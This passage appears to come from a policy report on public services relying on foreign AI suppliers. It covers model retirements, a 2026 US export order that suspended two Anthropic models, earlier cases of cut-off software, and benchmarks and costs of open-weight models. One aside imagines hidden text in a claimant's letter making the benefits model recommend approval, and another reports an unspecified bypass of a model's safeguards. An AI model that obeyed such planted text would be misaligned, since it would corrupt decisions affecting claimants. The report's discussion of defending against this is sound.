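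Data handling is even harder to check, because no test the office can run will show whether a supplier deletes a letter after 30 days or who has read it in the meantime. The most a customer can usually get is an auditor's report, which OpenAI's 2025 agreement offered once a year on written request. The same agreement required customers to accept OpenAI's calculation of their usage. The office can count the tokens in a letter and in the reply, but it has to trust the supplier's count of any hidden reasoning tokens.

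### Hold-up without intent

Suppliers mostly explain retirements by their own costs. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and OpenAI, in a customer email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, cites reliability and simpler model choice. Both explanations are plausible, since every old model takes up computers that could serve a newer one. Nothing in these cases suggests that a supplier retired a model to pressure the customers who depended on it.

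The effect on the benefits office is still similar to hold-up. The office invested in one version of the model, and the supplier can make part of that investment worthless without compensation. Customers who have built around a supplier's service can't easily leave, so the supplier has less reason to consider their retesting costs when it sets a retirement date.

A retirement also briefly weakens the supplier's hold over the buyer. In the earlier example, a rival's offer keeps the current supplier from charging more than 25 a year. If the supplier retires its model, the office must pay to test and approve the replacement even if it stays. Suppose this costs 7 a year, spread over the replacement's life. The office would then leave if the supplier charged more than 18 a year.

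Short notice makes it hard to use this opportunity. With 60 days, the office has time to test the replacement its supplier recommends, but probably not three rivals as well. This may help explain why far more companies move to a newer model from the same supplier than switch suppliers. Six months' notice could therefore be worth more to a government than a small discount, because the government would have time to get a competing offer it could actually accept.

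An office should welcome some changes at short notice. If someone discovered that hidden text in a claimant's letter could make the model recommend approval, the office would want the supplier to fix this within days, even if the fix slightly changed other answers. A contract could require six months' notice for retirements that save the supplier money and allow immediate changes for security, with a written explanation afterwards. The supplier would still decide which reason applied, and both can apply at once, as GPT-4o's retirement showed.

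## Case reports: access withdrawn by a government or a supplier

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to stop serving its two newest models to foreigners. Suppliers usually give customers weeks or months of notice before they retire a model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model. Older cases involving email, business software and satellite signals help show how unusual it was.

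### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by NewsTimes. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) and Spencer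 Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) both report the 90-minute deadline, but they are law firm commentaries and may rely on the same press reports.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. An American company's account might serve a Canadian employee, whom the order also covered. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown to the following day, but Anthropic announced it on June 12, and Rozenshtein says it happened within hours.

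Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describe how access returned in stages.

| Who | Lost | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| General customers in all countries | Fable 5 | July 1 on Anthropic's own services; no date given for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds |
| Approved American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure | Mythos 5 | From June 26 |
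| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | After June 30, as Anthropic agreed wider access with the government |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Exempt for Mythos 5 from June 26; Fable 5 after June 30 |

For five days, some American organisations could use the less restricted model while nobody could use the one designed for the public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world. Fable 5 also returned with a new safety filter, which Anthropic admits blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. A customer that had tested the model in its first three days would have needed to repeat some tests.

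Anthropic left all its older models running. A public service that had pinned an earlier version of Claude, as GOV.UK Chat had in 2025, would have kept its access under this order. A benefits office that needs 14 weeks to approve a model could not have put Fable 5 into service in three days.

An order six months later would have done more damage. By then, the office might have been using the model to draft 25,000 letters a day, so an 18-day suspension would have stopped 450,000 drafts. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to write a letter, the office would have needed about 520 people working eight hours a day to keep up. The suspension would have ended long before the office finished testing a rival, so it would have needed a replacement it could use at once, such as the previous Claude model with its instructions and approvals kept current, or an open-weight system already running.

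### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter, so the government's case comes from officials' other statements. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, said that the reported flaw was grave and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official describes the order in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* as a last resort after hours of pleading with the company.

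There is a reasonable argument for acting fast. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its safeguards. If those safeguards had failed, anyone with a Fable account might have had a serious hacking tool, and officials could not have recalled what the model had already produced. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, oppose the order but accept that such a failure could give an attacker real advantages.

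Anthropic replied that the report did not justify recalling a commercial model. It had said at launch that no company could make safeguards perfect, and it argued that rival models already on sale had the capabilities at issue. It said the government's standard would require every frontier developer to stop releasing models. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear technical grounds. It had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. After two weeks of joint work, it reported that government testers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

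Outsiders cannot fully settle the disagreement because the government has not published its evidence. The two sides were already fighting in court. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This could mean that the government singled Anthropic out, or that the other companies had not refused a request.

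Foreign customers were not involved in this dispute. Washington did not ask their governments for a concession, so the suspension was not the kind of threat that Clayton and colleagues model. It does show that Washington has the means to carry out such a threat within hours. A cloud company's promise to fight suspension orders would not have helped much, because Commerce sent its order to the model's developer and the cloud companies lost access along with everyone else.

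In the June 26 letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement altogether. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce can restrict access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

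### How an export law reached an API call

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. BIS normally adds a control by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for a particular kind of export, effective immediately. Just Security notes that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

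Lutnick relied on a provision of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule covers a short list of countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Even a Canadian hospital needed a licence.

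Earlier American controls on AI had mostly covered chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and controlled the weights of some powerful models for the first time. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes a threshold based on the amount of computing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The rule would not have affected ordinary API customers even if it had been in force, because their supplier keeps the weights.

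An API call moves only text, and BIS had treated such transactions as services in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's summary, using software on someone else's servers is not an export if the customer receives no controlled technology or source code. The three opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026.

The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. But the rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not by itself a release. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives a release, but a customer who only reads the model's answers probably doesn't.

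The government could reply that access leads to copying, since a rival can send a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. The government could also argue that individual answers count as controlled technology when they contain information needed to build controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. It would cover working attack code but hardly a letter about housing benefit, so it would be a weak basis for cutting off the benefits office.

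Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The order ended a week later, before that question was resolved. Meanwhile, four members of the House of Representatives asked the department what evidence it had, what would persuade it to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether it had followed the consultation process that the act requires for emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

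These legal doubts offer foreign governments little reassurance. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of restricted technology, though the bill was still pending at the end of June. The Treasury has separate sanctions powers, and its measures against Russia already cover some cloud services. Even a successful lawsuit would probably take longer than 18 days.

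Open-weight models are in a different position in law as well as in practice, because published software mostly falls outside the export regulations.

### Review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation with developers on frontier models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that what followed looks a lot like licensing.

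On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release by July 8. On July 17, CNBC reported that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this report with the White House's description of the arrangement as voluntary. Companies know what happened to Anthropic, so they may find it hard to decline an invitation to cooperate.

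The administration completed its framework in early August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes a 30-day government review before release, during which developers would have to keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Approved "trusted partners" would get some models early. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

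The White House had still not published the text of its framework for testing AI models on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the text was still unpublished on October 13 and listed sharing with foreign governments among the unanswered questions. Developers have continued to release models since then, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November. But the public record up to mid-October contains no criteria that a foreign ministry could use to predict whether Washington will delay a model, for how long, or for which countries.

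Review before release disrupts most public services less than the June order did, because a 30-day delay doesn't interrupt a service that runs on last year's model. The delay matters more to the people who defend a country's networks, since they may face attackers with newer tools. After the June order, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help set such controls instead of having them imposed.

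### Email, refineries and Russian offices

The record of disputes over withdrawn access is longer for ordinary office software. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigations of Israel. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

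Both accounts can be true if the court and Microsoft arranged together to disconnect one person. The dispute is over who made that decision and how freely. Either way, a sanction aimed at one official led the court to doubt whether it could rely on its office software. In October 2025, German press reports described plans to replace Microsoft's products with openDesk, a German open-source package.

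On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner about 49 percent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff and petitioned the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off without notice from data and tools it had paid for. Microsoft restored the services by July 30.

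Neither India nor the United States, Microsoft's home country, had imposed these sanctions. A multinational supplier also has to follow the law in other large markets where it operates, so a buyer country should ask which governments have legal authority over its supplier. For an American model sold through a European subsidiary, these might include the European Union as well as the United States.

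Foreign companies left Russia for a mixture of legal, commercial and moral reasons. Within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft had stopped new sales there, and Oracle and SAP had announced suspensions. SAP later let cloud customers who were not under sanctions choose between having their data deleted, returned or moved abroad. The remaining cloud services faced further restrictions in March 2024, when EU limits on business-management and design software took effect and Microsoft prepared to suspend dozens of products for Russian companies.

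Software installed on a customer's own computers generally kept working without normal updates or support, so Russian companies could go on using some products for years after the supplier left. An office with downloaded model weights would be in a similar position, while an office that only calls an API would be closer to SAP's cloud customers.

### When the supplier chooses its customers

American developers have also excluded Chinese customers by their own decision. OpenAI never officially offered its API in China, but many developers there reached it through intermediaries. In June 2024, it warned them it would block traffic from unsupported places starting July 9. Chinese competitors, including Alibaba and Zhipu AI, promptly offered free or discounted tokens and help with switching. Microsoft said its arrangements for selling OpenAI's models to Chinese customers had not changed.

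In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to cover ownership as well as location. It barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever the company was based. Anthropic said that the laws of those countries could force companies to share data or assist intelligence services. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

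Under the ownership rule, a benefits office in a country that Anthropic serves could lose access if the integrator that holds its account is a local subsidiary of a Chinese group. The office could avoid this by holding the account in its own name.

The table sets out the main features of each case.

| Case | Trigger | Notice | Duration | Legal remedy | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US export order | About 90 minutes for Anthropic, none for customers | 18 days | One customer sued; the order ended first | Older Claude models, rival suppliers |
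| ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | US sanctions on an individual | Unclear | No public report of restoration | No known case against Microsoft | Swiss email service |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions | None, according to Nayara | About eight days | Petition in an Indian court; service returned within days | Indian email service |
| Software in Russia, from 2022 | Invasion and sanctions | Days to months | Continuing for many products | None that brought the suppliers back | Installed copies, Russian software |
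| OpenAI in China, 2024 | Company policy | About two weeks | Continuing | None apparent | Chinese models, Microsoft's cloud |

Nayara probably had the most useful legal remedy, because it could go to court at home in India, where Microsoft has a large business. The petition's effect is unclear, since Microsoft may have been checking its legal position anyway. Still, a buyer country whose courts can reach the supplier's local assets has some leverage that it would lack in Washington.

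### Threats that leave no record

The five cases show that suppliers and governments withdraw access and that a buyer may have no time to prepare, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens. The June order is the only export control so far to cut off a commercial AI model. If such orders came at random and at a steady rate, one in three years would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one a century to nearly two a year. Even that assumption is doubtful, because the order came from one administration during a feud with one company.

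Public cases are also unlikely to be typical. According to Sacks, the government first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it. If Anthropic had quietly withdrawn Fable 5 that afternoon, customers might have seen a notice about technical problems, and researchers would have counted the withdrawal as a supplier's decision. OpenAI's staged launch of GPT-5.6 is a partial example of a government getting what it wanted without an order, and the public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it.

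Demands on buyer countries are even harder to observe. A finance minister who drops a digital tax after a private warning about AI access has good reason to present the decision as an ordinary change of policy. The supplier's government may also prefer silence, since an open threat would encourage other countries to look for other suppliers. Leaked documents or memoirs may eventually reveal some of these episodes. For now, the absence of a public case in which Washington traded model access for a concession from an ally is only weak evidence that no one has hinted at such a trade.

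Cases also capture dramatic interruptions more often than small ones. A ministry that waits an extra month for a model, or gets a version with more topics blocked, is unlikely to sue. Over several years, such delays could matter more than one 18-day shutdown.

### How countries respond to access they could lose

Graylin and Rosenwasser list three responses that came almost immediately after the June order. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted its availability across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk.

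They describe all three as responses to the order, but large models take a long time to train, so work on them probably began before it. The order may have changed the launch dates, and it certainly gave the companies something to advertise. Buyers on OpenRouter were already moving to open-weight models before Lutnick's letter, so the later growth of Chinese models there is weak evidence of a loss of trust. A better test will be whether governments pay for alternatives once the news has faded.

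In a comparable older case, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, and companies could generally export only weak versions. A browser sold abroad might use a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while the American version used a 128-bit key. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days, using idle time on ordinary computers.

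The export version of Lotus Notes, an American email program used in the Swedish government, gave the US National Security Agency part of each encryption key. The keys were 64 bits long, but the software enclosed 24 of those bits in a form the agency could read. The agency therefore had to search only 40 bits, about 17 million times fewer possibilities than anyone else. Lotus had announced this publicly, but the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported in 1997 that it was news to many Swedish users, including members of parliament and the tax authority.

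Foreign programmers wrote their own encryption software. In Australia, Eric Young wrote SSLeay, a free encryption library that later became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet now uses. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the export restrictions reduced their sales without making anyone safer, and Washington removed most of the restrictions in 2000.

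The mathematics behind strong encryption was public, and a few good programmers could turn it into a product. A country that wants to run an open-weight model is in a fairly similar position, provided it has the computers. Training a frontier model is different because it takes enormous computing power and the model soon becomes outdated. The encryption case therefore suggests that controls on something easy to copy will weaken over time, but it gives much less reason to expect dozens of new frontier developers.

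The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a closer parallel for training a national model. American military satellites broadcast the signal free to everyone, but until May 2000 the Pentagon deliberately degraded the civilian version, so a receiver could be wrong by up to 100 metres. European governments worried about relying on a signal that a foreign military could degrade or deny. The European Commission proposed its own system, Galileo, in 1999, and transport ministers approved it in 2002 despite American objections. Industrial ambitions also played a part. Indian accounts trace India's regional navigation system partly to an American refusal to share GPS data during the 1999 war with Pakistan at Kargil.

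President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in 2000, and in 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not be capable of it. Clayton and colleagues think a hegemon can benefit from making this sort of promise, and removing the equipment makes the promise more believable than a policy statement would. Europe went ahead with Galileo anyway, perhaps because the American military could still jam the signal over a particular region.

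Galileo began offering its first services in December 2016, nearly 18 years after the Commission proposed it, and by then the EU had spent billions of euros. GPS changed slowly enough for a late alternative to be useful. A national AI model that took only three years to build would still start far behind the models its users could buy.

Most European phones now use GPS and Galileo together. When a fault took Galileo out of service for about six days in July 2019, receivers that could use GPS kept working on the American signal. An office can get the same protection from two AI models only if it has tested both and they don't depend on the same government.

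## Capability tests: how well open-weight models can stand in

A fallback model protects a country only if it does the work well enough. For the benefits office, the strongest candidate is an open-weight model. The best open-weight models of December 2026 can handle much of a public service's routine work. On harder work, estimates of their lag behind closed models range from two to ten months.

### One model, several gaps

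Researchers measure the gap in months by finding a closed model that had already reached an open-weight model's score and counting the time between the two releases. Different tests can give very different answers for the same model. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked level with closed models only two months old. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put V4 five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks and further behind on long ones.

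CAISI's scores show where V4 fell short of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
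| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult security challenges | 71% | 32% |

Public tests overstate a model's ability if its developer has tuned it for them or if the questions have leaked into its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. CAISI may be biased, since it belongs to the department that cut off Fable 5 and Washington wants American models to win. But it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. Its estimate of an eight-month gap also agrees with the independent estimate for private tests.

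CAISI used a method from school testing to combine the results. The method gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and it assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of a right answer. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times V4's. On a question that V4 gets right half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time, a gain of 43 percentage points. The same lead adds less than 5 points on an easy question that V4 gets right 95 percent of the time, because GPT-5.5 would reach 99.6 percent.

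A gap in months also depends on how fast the leading models were improving. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models between January and May 2026 trailed the leaders by four months on average, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed developers released nothing for half a year and open-weight models did not improve either, the gap would grow by six months but stay the same in points.

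### The position in December 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the model with closed models on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

| Model on December 3 | Score | First closed model to match it | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
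| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then. Raschka's comparison has no score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But Epoch AI reported in November that Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own index, so Kimi is probably about as far behind Astra as it is behind Fable 5.2.

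Scores on the same company's Intelligence Index have been less stable. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that in October Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. By December, Kimi's score was 46 or 47, 11 or 12 points behind the leaders, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Newer closed models could widen the gap but not lower Kimi's own score, which probably fell because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index between versions. If a ministry's tender required a model to score "within five points of the leader", its chosen model could fail that condition without having changed.

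### Which work the gap affects

Some tasks have a fixed standard. Once an open-weight model can translate a letter accurately, for example, a better closed model adds little. Other tasks, such as defending a network against attackers who also use the newest models, have a standard that keeps rising. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes how the best closed models keep making new tasks possible, and how the cost of a task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it.

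Most of the benefits office's work is of the fixed kind. To answer claimants from official guidance, the model mainly has to follow text that the office's software finds and sends with the question, so it needs little knowledge of its own. Companies already use open-weight models for similar work. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews. People who translate text on OpenRouter also choose much weaker models than programmers do.

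Small differences in accuracy add up when a model handles 25,000 letters a day. If the closed model gets 96 percent of drafts right and the open-weight model 94 percent, the open-weight model would produce 500 more faulty drafts a day. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to rewrite each one, the office would need about ten more people. Independence may be worth the extra staff, but the office should know how many it would need before it threatens to switch.

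The tests from CAISI and the UK institute provide little evidence about such work. CAISI covered cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and the UK institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. An office that writes in a smaller language has even less evidence. *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of tests in African languages by Adelani and colleagues, found that the best open-weight model at the time reached only about three-fifths of GPT-4o's score. Both kinds of model have improved a great deal since, so the figure is out of date, but it is a good reason not to assume that a small gap in English means a small gap in Yoruba. The office can get better evidence by comparing the models on its own test letters.

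The gap is wider for difficult programming, where V4 solved 44 percent of the PortBench tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 78 percent. It is also wide in cybersecurity. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with the strongest closed models. On a benchmark of 41 real software flaws, K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24 percent. K3 reached the most serious outcome on none of the flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, and the strongest closed models completed 28.5.

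The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. Ordinary customers can't do that, and Fable's safeguards divert many security questions to weaker models. The gap between K3 and what a foreign ministry can buy is therefore smaller than the gap in these scores, unless the ministry belongs to an approved programme such as Glasswing.

K3.1 Pro is much closer to the frontier. According to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. For defensive work, Aspen Digital cites evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 did well against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at half the cost. A national cyber centre could therefore do useful work with an open-weight model, but its analysts would be about four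 months behind an attacker with the best closed model.

### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion of them, about 4 percent, for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialised parts, and each token passes through a few of them. This saves computing but not memory, because the next token may use different parts and the machine must keep all of them ready.

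Nvidia's H200, one of the two chips CAISI rented to test V4, has 141 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per weight, the weights alone would fill 20 H200s. Servers usually hold eight chips, and the system also needs working memory for the letters it is reading, so the office would need three servers. Storing the weights at half a byte each would halve the memory they take up, but it might make the model less accurate, which the office would have to test for.

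The table compares three open-weight models at an assumed rent of $5 an hour per chip. Actual rents vary widely, and the yearly cost changes in proportion.

| Model | Weights | Memory at one byte each | H200 chips | Yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 terabytes | 24 | $1,050,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 terabytes | 16 | $700,000 |
| A Qwen 3.5 model | 35 billion | 35 gigabytes | 2, one as a spare | $88,000 |

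The office would also need engineers to keep the system running at night and install security fixes. Six engineers at $150,000 each would bring the Kimi installation to about $2 million a year, and a backup site would raise that to $3 million. These are rough estimates, but the main difference from an API is that the cost barely depends on how much the office uses the system. On Fable 5.2, the office's letters cost about $550,000 a year with short drafts and $2.4 million with long reasoning. Moonshot sells K3.1 Pro through its own API for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of Fable's price, so the same letters would cost about $140,000 or $590,000. On these assumptions, running its own copy would cost the office more than three times as much as buying the model from its developer, even with long reasoning.

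Several agencies could share one installation, because with short drafts the office would generate only about 145 output tokens a second around the clock, far less than three such servers should manage. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend that smaller countries pool their AI capability regionally and keep control over running models, since few could afford to train one at the frontier.

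For routine work, the smallest model in the table may be enough. Epoch AI's index puts Alibaba's hosted version of it at about 145, level with Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025. The index is based on difficult questions, so it doesn't measure whether the model can write a clear letter about housing benefit. The office could test that by buying two chips, which would be easy to approve.

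### The same model at different hosts

An office that doesn't want to run its own machines can pay one of many hosting companies for access to an open-weight model. If that company raises its price, the office can switch to another that offers the same weights, though the service may differ. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosts of Chinese open-weight models in the last three months of 2025, using records from AI Ping, a service that sends customers' requests to different hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, of which 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models.

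Many hosts charged close to the developer's official price, so they differed less in price than in how quickly they answered, how much text they accepted at once and how they reported errors. A host can claim to support a standard interface and still return the wrong error code or an empty message. If the benefits office's software relies on those codes to pass a failed letter to a caseworker, the letter could be lost.

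Sending each request to a suitable host instead of directly to the developer cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38 percent and raised the speed of DeepSeek V3.2 by about 90 percent. Li and colleagues work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers want this kind of routing. They did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good.

Answer quality could well differ between hosts, since a host can save memory by storing the weights less precisely. A second host is therefore a usable alternative only after the office has run its test letters there. A copy on the office's own machines avoids uncertainty about what a host has done, though the office can still set it up wrongly. The office can easily imitate CAISI's check by running a public benchmark and comparing the score with the one the developer published.

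### Whether new models will keep coming

Nobody can recall or retire weights that the office has already downloaded. The UK institute counts this as a benefit for users but also as a permanent risk, because a dangerous model can't be recalled either. The office's copy can stay useful when housing benefit rules change, because the office sends the current rules with each request.

A copy of an open-weight model falls behind as closed models improve. The best closed score on the Progress Index rose by 45 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, or about nine a month. If that pace continued and no better open-weight model appeared, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 140 points behind the best closed model in a year, compared with 31 now.

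In the bargaining example, an office already running the open-weight system paid its supplier 18.5 and kept 81.5. If new closed models raised the value of the supplier's service from 100 to 120 while the old standby stayed at 85, the price would rise to 28.5 and the office would keep 91.5. With an ageing standby, the supplier therefore captures half of each improvement, but the office still keeps what it already had.

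New open-weight releases may become rarer. Alibaba, whose Qwen models many organisations have adopted, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without publishing the weights. On December 3, DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set new conditions. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for DeepSeek's own API is no longer automatically approved for download.

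Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a Chinese news report, describes the three levels of DeepSeek's release policy. DeepSeek can publish a model if it judges the risk lower than that of the strongest open-weight model already available. A model that reaches or passes that level but stays below the closed frontier must meet extra conditions. At the closed frontier or beyond, DeepSeek will publish only if it has documented a safety margin. The policy concerns cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so it is more likely to hold back a model with strong hacking skills than one that is only good at writing letters. It is therefore a greater concern for a cyber centre that relies on open weights than for a benefits office.

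American policy may slow Chinese developers too. EconoTimes reported in November that limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and extend Moonshot's wait until its next release from six months to a year or more. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic said in October that others had tried on an industrial scale to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, and it added technical barriers. If some Chinese progress came from such copying, the barriers will widen the gap.

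American open-weight models are a partial substitute. Amazon's Ergo, published on December 1, needs less than half as much memory as Kimi but is about three months further behind the frontier.

### Washington's options

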